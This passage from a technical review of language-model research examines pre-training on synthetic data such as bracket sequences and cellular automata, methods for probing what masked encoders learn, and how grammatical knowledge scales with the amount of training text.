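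The models were fine-tuned on six tasks: summarising news, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), two tasks that turn requests into a formal notation, translating Java code into C#, and identifying chemicals that could produce a given compound. On average, pre-training on the Set task gave 65% of the gain that the published T5 got from its pre-training, and the Identity task gave 46%. A much more elaborate task based on logical substitution gave 67%.

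The results behind these averages vary widely by task. Identity gave 67% of the gain on news summaries but only 15% on SQuAD, where finding the answer takes more than copying. Set gave 52% of the gain on SQuAD.

Wu and colleagues then tested how much of the benefit came from the scale of the weights. They replaced each block of weights in the Set model with random draws from a bell curve that had the same mean and standard deviation as the block. For a block containing the weights −1, 2, 2 and 5, for example, the curve would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. This destroys any pattern in the individual weights, but a network starting from the new weights still got 39% of the gain from natural pre-training.

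Part of the gain from pre-training on synthetic tasks came from shrinking the learned multipliers that T5 uses to rescale tokens' vectors before each attention layer. These multipliers normally start at 1, but in the models trained on synthetic tasks, their average had fallen below 0.4 in most layers. Setting them all to 0.2 in a network with no pre-training raised its news-summary score from 18.9 to 28.2. Across the six tasks, lowering the multipliers gave 21% of the gain from pre-training on natural text. Self-attention compares tokens by multiplying pairs of these vectors, so a multiplier of 0.2 shrinks the comparison scores to 4% of what they would be with a multiplier of 1. That spreads attention more evenly at the start of training, which may make the network easier to train.

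An untrained T5 is therefore a weak baseline, and comparisons with it exaggerate how much knowledge pre-training provides. Text was still the better training material. A T5 trained on Wikipedia for only 10,000 steps, as many as the Set model, got 77% of the gain. It also beat the models trained on synthetic tasks at code translation and chemistry, where knowledge of English should matter least.

### Masked encoders trained on matching numbers

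Two studies by Chiang and Lee are closer to this report's subject because they used masked encoders and GLUE. In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), Chiang and Lee pre-trained a RoBERTa model with 41 million parameters on sequences of integers. Before fine-tuning, they assigned each integer's vector to an unrelated English token, so the vector for 0 might become the starting vector for "is".

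In one dataset, every integer in a sequence occurs twice, as in "7 3 7 9 3 9", so the model can fill in a masked integer by finding the one that has no partner. In a second version, the pairs are nested like brackets. A third dataset consists of blocks of consecutive numbers in scrambled order, such as "14 12 15 13", and the model can infer a masked number from the rest of its block.

The table shows how many points each kind of pre-training added to the score of an untrained network. Chiang and Lee averaged six GLUE tasks, leaving out CoLA and RTE because their scores were unstable. The average in the last column also leaves out STS-B, a task in which the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning.

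| Pre-training data | Six tasks | STS-B alone | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +20.5 | +65.1 | +11.5 |
| Kannada, a language of southern India | +14.7 | +55.0 | +6.7 |
| Pairs at any distance | +14.5 | +58.5 | +5.7 |
| Scrambled blocks of 64 | +12.4 | +49.7 | +5.0 |
| Nested pairs | +12.0 | +43.4 | +5.8 |
| Pairs side by side | +7.2 | +19.9 | +4.6 |
| Random integers | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.0 |

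Pairs at any distance gave 71% of the gain from English and did about as well as a real language other than English. But much of this comes from STS-B, a test of sentence similarity. Sentences that share words often have similar meanings, so a model can do well on it partly by finding repeated tokens. Without STS-B, the share falls to 50%. Matching tokens doesn't help a model learn that "dull" is a criticism, and on SST-2, in which the model classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, pairs lowered the score by 1.1 points while English raised it by 4.3.

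Chiang and Lee also devised a trick version of QNLI, a test in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. They replaced the sentence with a second copy of the question, so the correct response was always no. The English model's score fell from 84.5 on the ordinary test to 64.8 on the trick version, while the nested-pairs model's fell from 79.4 to 1.0. The nested-pairs model seems to have treated shared words as a sign of a correct answer. A model trained on Kannada scored only 8.6 on the trick version, so the failure may come from a lack of training on English text rather than from training on artificial data.

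Their earlier study, *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (Chiang and Lee, 2020), included CoLA, the acceptability task. On CoLA's 100-point scale, the English model scored 34 and the untrained network 13. The main models trained on nested pairs scored 11 and 14, and the Kannada model scored 12. Training on nested pairs raised the average over eight GLUE tasks from 54 to about 66, compared with 72 for English, but did not help on CoLA, which tests English grammar most directly. Each score comes from a single fine-tuning run, so small differences mean little.

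### Does the structure need to be nested?

Phrases can contain other phrases, as in "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired". Some linguists regard this nesting as the defining feature of human language, and nested brackets are a simple imitation of it. Several studies have tested whether nesting itself helps a network learn language or whether any link between tokens is enough.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, to predict the next token in various kinds of data. They then froze the network's main weights and trained new word vectors on Spanish. They measured performance by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

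| Data used for pre-training | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words at their Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Pairs that can cross | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Pairing helped a great deal, but nesting made no difference. The result for code is harder to generalise, because when Chiang and Lee trained their masked encoder on the same Java programs, it scored only two points higher on GLUE than an untrained network.

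In these experiments, both members of a pair were the same token. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, objected that grammar usually links different words, such as "I" and "am". They gave the opening and closing members separate tokens, for example "<5" and "5>", and found that nesting then helped. After causal pre-training, a small Transformer with frozen layers reached a perplexity of 160.6 on English with nested pairs and 175.7 with pairs that could cross. With identical tokens, nested pairs did worse, at 212.4 compared with 191.9 for pairs that could cross.

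They also pre-trained small encoders with MLM, froze them, and trained a parser on top. Nested pairs again worked better than crossing ones, and separate tokens better than identical ones. Pre-training on data without pairs was no better than leaving the weights random, even when all the words in a sentence came from a shared artificial "topic". For MLM, then, learning that words occur together was not enough to help with parsing.

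Ri and Tsuruoka offer an explanation based on a probe that identifies a token's neighbours from its vector. Encoders trained on independently drawn tokens retained even less information about the neighbours than encoders with random weights. Context is useless for predicting such tokens, so the encoders learned to discard it. Encoders trained with MLM on nested pairs retained more information than those with random weights, especially about the closest neighbours.

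In a third study, *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained GPT-2-sized models on sequences of 250 kinds of bracket. They matched the distances between paired brackets in the crossing and nested versions, so that the two differed only in structure. They then trained all the weights on English, Japanese or Basque. In each language, the crossing version gave the lowest perplexity, followed by the nested version, repeated blocks of ten tokens, and random tokens. Adding 1% of crossing data to the nested data also helped.

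In these studies, training on data in which tokens predict one another works better than training on independently drawn tokens, but there is no consistent evidence that nesting is the reason. The studies differ in network, objective, choice of paired tokens and whether the researchers froze the weights, and any of these differences could change how the datasets rank.

### Abstract data before text

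More recent work mostly uses artificial data as a brief warm-up before ordinary pre-training. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated short sequences with simple algorithms. Besides Set and Identity, the tasks included sorting tokens, merging two lists without duplicates, and simulating a stack, where items are added to and removed from the top and the model must list those that remain. The researchers trained GPT-2-style decoders on one kind of this data at a time, then on text or code.

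After a warm-up of 2.1 million tokens, a model needed only 55% as much web text to match the loss of a model trained on 655 million tokens of text alone. The warm-up was about 0.3% the size of the second model's training text.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a more varied source of data. In a cellular automaton, all the cells in a grid change state together, following a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state based on its neighbours. Here the grid is 12 × 12, each cell has one of ten states, and the rule is a tiny neural network with random weights. For each training sequence, a program draws a new rule and a random starting grid, then runs the automaton for many steps.

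The program cuts each grid into 36 squares of four cells and turns each square into one of 10,000 tokens, one for each possible pattern. A sequence of about 2,000 tokens covers some 50 successive grids. The program discards sequences that a standard compression tool can shrink to half their size or less, which removes the most repetitive ones. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so memorising it is of little use, and the model has to infer it from the earlier grids to predict the later ones.

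Lee and colleagues first trained models on 164 million tokens from the automata, then on text, mathematics or code. This warm-up mostly lowered the final perplexity by 4% to 6%, and by 8.6% for one model with 400 million parameters. A 6% reduction in perplexity is a fall of about 0.06 in the loss per token. The models also reached the final perplexity of models without the warm-up 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, counting the warm-up tokens. Warming up on the automata worked better than warming up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The rest of the training was already on text, so the extra text may have added less that was new.

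Both teams tested whether better-scaled weights could explain the gains. Lee and colleagues found that the full warm-up beat a control based on weight statistics. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of small models trained on algorithmic tasks, most of the benefit disappeared. Their finding need not conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, who used different tasks and networks and also found that weight statistics left a large part of the gain unexplained.

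Lee and colleagues found the useful weights mainly in the attention layers, and *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), a study of training on music before text, also attributes the benefit to attention. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, were more useful for natural language.

The benefits of bracket data also depend on the random seed. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, followed up an earlier single run in which brackets had saved 33% of the training tokens. They trained models on six European languages, with two tokenizers and three seeds. For their smallest models, 20 of 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket data improved with all three seeds, six got worse with all three, and 22 had mixed results. English improved in seven of its eight combinations, so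 studies of English alone may overstate the benefit.

The tokenizer mattered too. Of the 20 consistent improvements, 15 came with the Llama tokenizer and five with Gemma's. The brackets were written as numbers, which the Gemma tokenizer splits into digits, so the model first has to learn which digits belong together. Riazhskykh and colleagues don't establish that the splitting caused the difference.

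### Which results apply to masked models?

The 2026 studies trained decoders to predict the next token, so the reduction in the amount of text they needed may not carry over to MLM. Lower perplexity after a warm-up also isn't evidence that the warm-up taught any English, because all the models later trained on text.

The results on weight scale also need a separate test on BERT. T5's encoder resembles BERT, but BERT applies its rescaling step after each attention layer, so lowering the same multipliers would have a different effect. In Chiang and Lee's 2021 study, pretraining on random integers gave no average gain on GLUE, which suggests that training alone does little for a masked encoder. In their 2020 study, though, random tokens added four or five points.

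A masked encoder can get half or more of the usual gain on a GLUE average without having seen English before fine-tuning. This could explain part of the high average of Alajrami and Aletras's character-code model. It does not explain that model's CoLA score of 42.0 well, because training on Chiang and Lee's nested pairs left the CoLA score at the level of an untrained model.

In masked encoders, the gain from artificial data also depended on keeping the pre-trained token vectors. When Chiang and Lee replaced these with random vectors before fine-tuning but kept the other layers' weights, the models did as badly as untrained networks. The decoders in the 2026 studies also started their text training with new token vectors, but they had hundreds of millions or billions of tokens of text to learn them from. A masked encoder pre-trained on integers and then fine-tuned directly on GLUE has to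 learn them from the labelled examples alone.

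## Can the tests tell a model that knows grammar from one that does not?

In the 2022 comparison of objectives, the models trained to predict words, first characters or ASCII codes all averaged about 76% on the nine probes. They may have learned nearly the same things about English, or the probes may be too coarse to detect differences in what they learned. If the probes are too coarse, we can conclude little about the objectives from the close scores.

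Fine-tuning may not solve this problem, because it can teach a model accidental patterns in the labelled examples and can even erase syntactic information from pre-training. Chang and Bergen left fine-tuned models out of their survey partly for these reasons.

### How a probe can learn the task itself

A probe is a classifier, so with enough labelled examples it can learn a good deal on its own. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that if a model's vectors only identified each word, a probe could still memorise that "walk" is a verb and score well without any grammar in the vectors.

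Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, a program assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "keys" gets the adverb tag, every "keys" in the corpus counts as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember its tag.

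Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These results come from probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but more than 21 points more accurate on random tags. Since it can memorise random tags this well, it might have reached 97.3% on real tags largely by memorising, so its score is poor evidence either for or against ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe relied on.

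*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. The paper's new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although a different test had suggested the opposite. A random tag depends on which word it belongs to, and a model's vectors contain that information, so some of the score on random tags may reflect the model.

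Alajrami and Aletras used probes with hidden units and did not report a control task. Hewitt and Liang's control task wouldn't transfer easily, because the nine probes label whole sentences. Memorising a tag for each word also wouldn't help with tense and number, because the target words in the test sentences do not appear in the probe's training data. A likelier shortcut in SubjNum is to predict whichever grammatical number is most frequent in the sentence.

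A control can be designed around whichever shortcut a probe might use. The same kind of problem arises in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), where probes predict whether copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For SubjNum, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among sentences with the same majority number. A simpler option would be to report the score on the quarter of sentences where the subject's number differs from the majority.

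### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

One probe can need much more effort than another to reach the same accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures accuracy and effort together by treating the probe as a way to compress labels.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the model's vectors, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, which costs few bits if the predictions are good. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total cost in bits is

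$$L = n_1 \log_2 K \;+\; \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks and $B_b$ is the set of examples in block $b$. For each example $j$, $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it sees the vector $x_j$, after training on all the blocks before block $b$.

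Suppose 10,000 singular-or-plural labels are encoded in three blocks that end at labels 100, 5,000 and 10,000. The first 100 labels take one bit each. With model A's vectors, a classifier trained on those 100 examples gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, so each later label takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the total is about 1,600 bits. With model B's vectors, the classifier is still at chance after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 5,000, so the second block takes 4,900 bits and the total is about 5,760. An ordinary probe trained on all the data would give the two models the same score.

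Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, before any layer has mixed in context, their probe scored 96.3% on random tags and only 93.7% on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on part-of-speech tagging fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code became about 50% longer.

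Only the total description length makes sense as a score. It is the sum of the bits needed to encode the labels and the bits needed to encode the probe, and a probe that takes few bits is not necessarily a sign of well-organised vectors. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) reports the two parts separately, and the probes that took the fewest bits generally belonged to networks with random weights. Those probes had learned almost nothing, so there was little to encode.

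The method is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). It would suit the comparison of objectives well, because each of the nine probes trains on 100,000 sentences, which may be enough for a classifier to extract number or tense even from vectors in which they are quite hard to find.

### The 2022 scores against an untrained network

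A simpler check is to subtract an untrained network's score from each model's score. Alajrami and Aletras list scores for an untrained BERT in a row above their own results but do not use them in their analysis. The next table gives these scores and the number of points by which each BASE model exceeds them.

| Probe | Untrained | MLM | S+R | First Char | ASCII | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
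| SentLen | 92.5 | +3.5 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| TreeDepth | 29.8 | +11.7 | +15.4 | +13.6 | +13.5 | +9.8 |
| TopConst | 55.2 | +21.7 | +28.4 | +25.9 | +26.2 | +16.2 |
| BShift | 50.1 | +36.4 | +41.2 | +34.9 | +32.6 | +18.8 |
| Tense | 63.8 | +24.7 | +24.0 | +22.2 | +24.9 | +8.3 |
| SubjNum | 67.4 | +20.0 | +21.3 | +21.5 | +21.7 | +6.9 |
| ObjNum | 63.7 | +20.1 | +20.8 | +22.7 | +21.0 | +6.6 |
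| SOMO | 50.6 | +11.1 | +9.0 | +5.9 | +3.4 | −0.2 |
| CoordInv | 50.3 | +15.2 | +18.9 | +16.2 | +18.2 | +13.0 |
| Average without SentLen | 53.9 | +20.1 | +22.4 | +20.4 | +20.2 | +9.9 |

Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the gaps between objectives unchanged but makes them larger relative to the scores. On the eight probes other than SentLen, Random's average is 86% of MLM's before the subtraction and 49% after it. Training adds hardly anything to SentLen scores. On SOMO, where a noun or verb may have been replaced, ASCII scores 7.7 points below MLM, which is more than two thirds of MLM's gain from training. On BShift, ASCII's gain is 90% of MLM's, and Random's is about half.

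The average gains of MLM, First Char and ASCII are practically identical, so the original finding survives the correction.

The untrained row, however, comes from a different set-up. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, took the architecture of the published lower-case BERT and set all the weights to random numbers. They used a different tokenizer and searched for the best classifier settings, which Alajrami and Aletras don't report doing. Both studies used the start-token vector. The quoted row also gives the score of the best untrained layer for each task, as calculated from the differences printed for each layer, and Alajrami and Aletras report their own models the same way. A wrong baseline would mostly distort the shares of MLM's gain. If the true untrained score on Tense were five points higher, Random's share would fall from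 a third to a sixth.

The results at the MEDIUM size, where MLM and Random had the same learning rate, cast more doubt on the probes. Averaged over the same eight probes, MLM and ASCII both score 71.8 and Random scores 69.6. On GLUE, Random was seven points behind MLM at this size. The random labels may have been informative, as they would be if each vocabulary entry kept its label. If they were not, an average over these probes barely distinguishes a model trained on words from one trained on noise.

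### One vector and the best of twelve layers

The probes use only the start token's vector, which MLM without next sentence prediction never trains directly. Training can still shape this vector in the lower layers, because other tokens use it through self-attention. Neither the other tokens nor the loss uses the last layer's version, so its contents are a by-product of training the other positions.

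The same goes for First Char, ASCII and Random, so the choice of vector shouldn't obviously favour any of them over MLM. Besides the published BERT, it may favour S+R. Even if the S+R loss includes the start token, the correct label there is always "original", which teaches little. But detecting misplaced words requires comparing each token with the whole passage, and the start token might be a convenient place to collect information for that comparison. Researchers could test this guess by averaging the vectors of all the tokens instead.

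The choice of layer matters more. Reporting each task's best layer helps MLM, whose scores drop at the end of the network. If Alajrami and Aletras had used only the last layer, as Sinha and colleagues did with their shuffled models, ASCII would have tied with MLM on BShift (82.4 to 82.3) and led by 4.7 points on Tense. MLM's lead on SOMO would have fallen from 7.7 points to 3.8.

Using the best layer is fairer if the question is what a model learned anywhere in the network, but picking the highest of twelve noisy scores inflates the result slightly. If all the layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would be about 0.8 points above the average. The inflation is larger for models whose scores are flat across the layers than for models with one clear peak. Zhang and colleagues avoided choosing a layer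 by having the probe learn how to weight the layers and the tokens within the phrase being probed, although that gives the probe more to learn.

### Minimal pairs without word probabilities

Minimal pairs need no classifier, so they avoid the problem of working out what the probe itself has learned. Since a masked model doesn't directly assign a probability to a whole sentence, researchers usually score each BLiMP sentence by hiding one token at a time and adding up the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens.

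An ASCII model can output only five codes, and "eat" and "eats" share one, so it must score them equally. Restricting the test to words with different codes doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example with four possible verbs, "are" (code 2) and "were" (code 0) are equally likely in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", but the ungrammatical "is" also has code 0. A model with perfect knowledge of agreement would give codes 0 and 2 the same probability, and so would score "is" and "are" equally.

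One solution is to freeze each encoder, train a new output layer to predict masked words, and then run BLiMP. That layer would have about 38 million weights (768 numbers per vector times a vocabulary of 50,000), and a probe that large could learn some grammar itself. For the comparison, every model would need the same new layer, including the MLM model and an untrained one.

Another option is to look at how the model's predictions change. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, tested masked models trained on 10 or 100 million words with a measure they call local affinity:

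$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(P^{\,i}_{s\setminus\{i\}},\; P^{\,i}_{s\setminus\{i,j\}}\big)$$

Here $P^{\,i}_{s\setminus\{i\}}$ is the model's prediction for word $i$ of sentence $s$ when only that word is masked, and $P^{\,i}_{s\setminus\{i,j\}}$ is its prediction when word $j$ is masked too. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. A high value means the model's prediction for word $i$ depends on word $j$.

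Rozner and colleagues used it on sentences such as "I was so happy that I won that I smiled", in which "so" belongs with the second "that". The best BabyLM model linked "so" more strongly to the correct "that" in 93.5% of the sentences. A weaker model did this in 71%, although it was no better than chance on a related test based on the probability of "so". The percentages appear to come from just 31 sentences, so the 71% is only suggestive.

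The formula doesn't require the predictions to be about words, so the measure should also work on First Char and ASCII models. In the "keys" example, a perfect ASCII model divides its prediction for the verb equally between codes 0 and 2. With "keys" masked too, the probabilities become ½, ¼ and ¼ for codes 0, 1 and 2. The divergence is 0.16 bits, half that of a perfect word-predicting model. Masking "cabinet" instead should leave the prediction unchanged. A researcher could therefore test whether an ASCII model uses the right noun for agreement without training anything new.

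### Information present and information used

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use to make predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by deleting a property from BERT's vectors and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

To delete information about parts of speech, for example, they trained a linear classifier to predict them and then projected the vectors onto the directions that this classifier ignored. They trained a new classifier on what was left, removed the directions it used, and continued until no linear classifier could do better than always choosing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for masked words, with the score for guessing in brackets.

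| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct before | Words correct after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4 (31.8) | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 90.7 (86.1) | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 (59.3) | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 (58.5) | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

A probe could read the start of a phrase from BERT's vectors about as accurately as the part of speech. But deleting part-of-speech information from the vectors lowered word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, while deleting information about phrase starts lowered it by less than one. With part of speech deleted, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

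The deletion removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may remove related properties along with the intended one. For grammatical relations such as "subject of", Elazar and colleagues had to remove so many directions that accuracy fell to 4.7%. Removing random directions had the same effect, so for masked words the experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses grammatical relations. In these tests they deleted properties only from the last layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Deleting phrase boundaries from the middle layers did make word prediction somewhat worse.

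They also found that BERT treats masked and visible words differently. Removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 for visible words, and around layer 3 and at layer 12 for masked words. Standard probes, including those in the 2022 study, use complete sentences, while MLM trains the model mainly to fill blanks.

Researchers could apply amnesic probing to the ASCII model and measure its accuracy on its own five codes. That model had the highest score on the probe for the subject's number. If deleting number made it worse at predicting the codes of "is", "are", "this" and "these", this would be direct evidence that it uses number to predict the labels of nearby words, as suggested earlier. If its accuracy did not change, the high probe score would need another explanation.

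### Comparing models with the same probe

Zhang and colleagues defend their use of ordinary probes on the grounds that their study compares models with each other. The probe has the same architecture and labelled examples for each model, so whatever it can learn by itself should raise every model's score. They also test networks with random weights, and attribute any improvement over those networks to the model's vectors rather than the probe.

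This defence works well for large differences but less well for small ones, because the same probe can exploit different shortcuts in different vectors. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. On random tags, it scored 71.2% and 65.2%. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe had less opportunity to memorise there and may have relied more on grammar, despite the slightly lower score.

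Comparing a trained model with an untrained one has the same weakness. A probe on an untrained version of ELMo scored 96.3% on real tags, almost as high as a probe on the trained model's second layer, and 75.7% on random tags. The untrained model's vectors make words easy to identify, and a probe can use that to score highly. A small gain over an untrained network therefore doesn't prove that the trained one learned little.

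For the 2022 models, the differences that recur at all three sizes deserve the most trust. ASCII leads MLM on TopConst, the probe for a sentence's top-level structure, by 4.5, 2.7 and 1.5 points from the largest size to the smallest. MLM leads on SOMO by 7.7, 3.4 and 3.6 points, and on BShift by 3.8, 0.8 and 3.7. MLM's clearest advantage is on SOMO, which tests whether a noun or verb makes sense in its sentence and so mostly measures meaning. Neither objective leads consistently across the syntax probes.

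## What changes with more text, a larger model and longer training?

Alajrami and Aletras trained all their models on the same 2.7 billion tokens. If a masked model can learn most of what the probes measure from a small fraction of that, their objectives may have scored similarly only because every model had more text than it needed. So it matters how quickly scores rise with more text, and whether longer training or a larger network has the same effect. Text, training time and model size usually increase together, and few studies of masked models vary one while holding the other two fixed.

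### From a million words to 30 billion

For *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 12 small-data versions of RoBERTa, the MiniBERTas. They trained three on each of four amounts of text from Wikipedia and self-published books: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. Zhang and colleagues then gave four kinds of test to these models and to the smaller published RoBERTa model, whose training text they estimated at about 30 billion words. For comparison, they estimate that a person learns a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words.

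On ten ordinary probing tasks, a curve fitted to the scores reaches 90% of the attainable improvement before 20 million words of training text. Syntactic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations, reach that level at about 10 million words, while scores on semantic tasks still rise slightly after 100 million. Scores on a pronoun task that requires common sense rise substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues also measured description length on the same tasks, which reflects how easily the information can be extracted, and the resulting curve looked much the same as the one for scores. They had expected the information to become easy to extract later than it became extractable at all.

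Fine-tuning results were very different. On most of the five SuperGLUE tasks tested, scores rose fastest after 1 billion words of pretraining text, and only one task possibly showed signs of levelling off at 30 billion.

BLiMP results fall in between. The table averages the three models for each amount of text. Filler-gap pairs test whether a question word has a matching gap later in the sentence, as in "I know what the waiter found". Island pairs test where such gaps are forbidden.

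| Words of text | All pairs | Determiner and noun | Subject and verb | Filler-gap | Islands | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6 | 60.6 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 49.3 | 65.8 |
| 10 million | 72.0 | 90.7 | 77.5 | 66.6 | 50.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 million | 78.4 | 94.4 | 84.2 | 76.6 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| 1 billion | 81.8 | 95.7 | 89.5 | 82.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| 30 billion | 85.4 | 97.0 | 91.9 | 90.1 | 80.7 | 69.8 |
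| People | 88.6 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 86.6 |

Models learn agreement from relatively little text. As the training text grows from 1 million to 10 million words, they make 83% of their total improvement on agreement between determiners and nouns, and 63% on agreement between subjects and verbs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agreement is easy because it mostly links nearby words and occurs in nearly every sentence, while dependencies on question words are rarer and span longer distances.

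They also write that 90% of the possible improvement on question-word dependencies occurs between 1 million and 100 million words, but their own scores don't support this. By 100 million words, the models have made 53% of their eventual gain on filler-gap pairs and only 40% on islands, where they still score at chance at 10 million words. The claim that 100 million words is enough for syntax is fair for the probe results and for agreement, but wrong for islands, where the largest single improvement comes after 1 billion words.

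### What else changed along with the text

The MiniBERTas differ in size as well as in training text. Warstadt and colleagues trained 25 models with different settings for each of the three smaller amounts of text and 10 for the largest, then kept the three for each amount that best predicted held-out text. The models they kept for 1 million words have 45 million parameters, and all the others have 125 million. The network therefore nearly triples in size at the same step where agreement improves most. The larger size probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, because the researchers chose the smaller network to avoid overfitting, and a larger one might well have done worse on so little text.

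Training time also varies. If sequences were 512 tokens long, the 10-million-word models could process at most 3 to 8 billion tokens, and the billion-word models at most 16 to 65 billion. Some runs may have ended sooner, since training stopped when the model no longer improved on held-out text. RoBERTa's longest schedule processes about 2 trillion tokens. If the smaller RoBERTa was trained on that schedule, the last model on every curve had 30 times as much text as the billion-word models and at least 30 times as much training. RoBERTa's text also included news and web pages, which were absent from the MiniBERTas' text.

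This matters most for SuperGLUE, where the last step brings much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which every T5 model processed 34 billion tokens, repeating its text if it had less than that. Models with about 500 million words of distinct text did roughly as well on downstream tasks as models with 34 billion. T5 differs from RoBERTa in several ways, but the comparison suggests that some of the apparent need for more text may be a need for more training.

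### Representing grammar and relying on it

SuperGLUE scores keep rising long after the probes level off. One explanation is that the tasks require common sense, which takes more text to learn. Another is that a model can represent a grammatical feature without using it in fine-tuning.

Warstadt and colleagues tested the second possibility with MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set. They fine-tuned each model on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then tested it on sentences for which the two rules give different labels. In one of the 20 tasks, the grammatical rule is that the main verb ends in "-ing", and the superficial rule is that the sentence contains "the".

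| Used for | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Testing | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
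| Testing | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

The sentences are strange because a program generated them from templates. Sentences in both classes contain verbs in "-ing", so the model has to find the main verb rather than look for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence. Test sentences come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by memorising the training patterns.

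The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the classifier's answers and the grammatical labels. It ranges from −1 for a classifier that uses only the superficial rule (looking for "the") and gets every test sentence wrong, to 1 for one that uses only the grammatical rule (checking the main verb) and gets every sentence right. A classifier that follows the grammatical rule on 80% of the sentences in each class scores 0.6.

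The result would mean little if a model couldn't detect the grammatical feature at all, so Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks, with only one rule to learn. Most models did almost perfectly, even with little pre-training text. But models pre-trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. They had trouble detecting adjectives and telling "Sue is eager to sleep" from "Sue is likely to sleep", which have different underlying structures.

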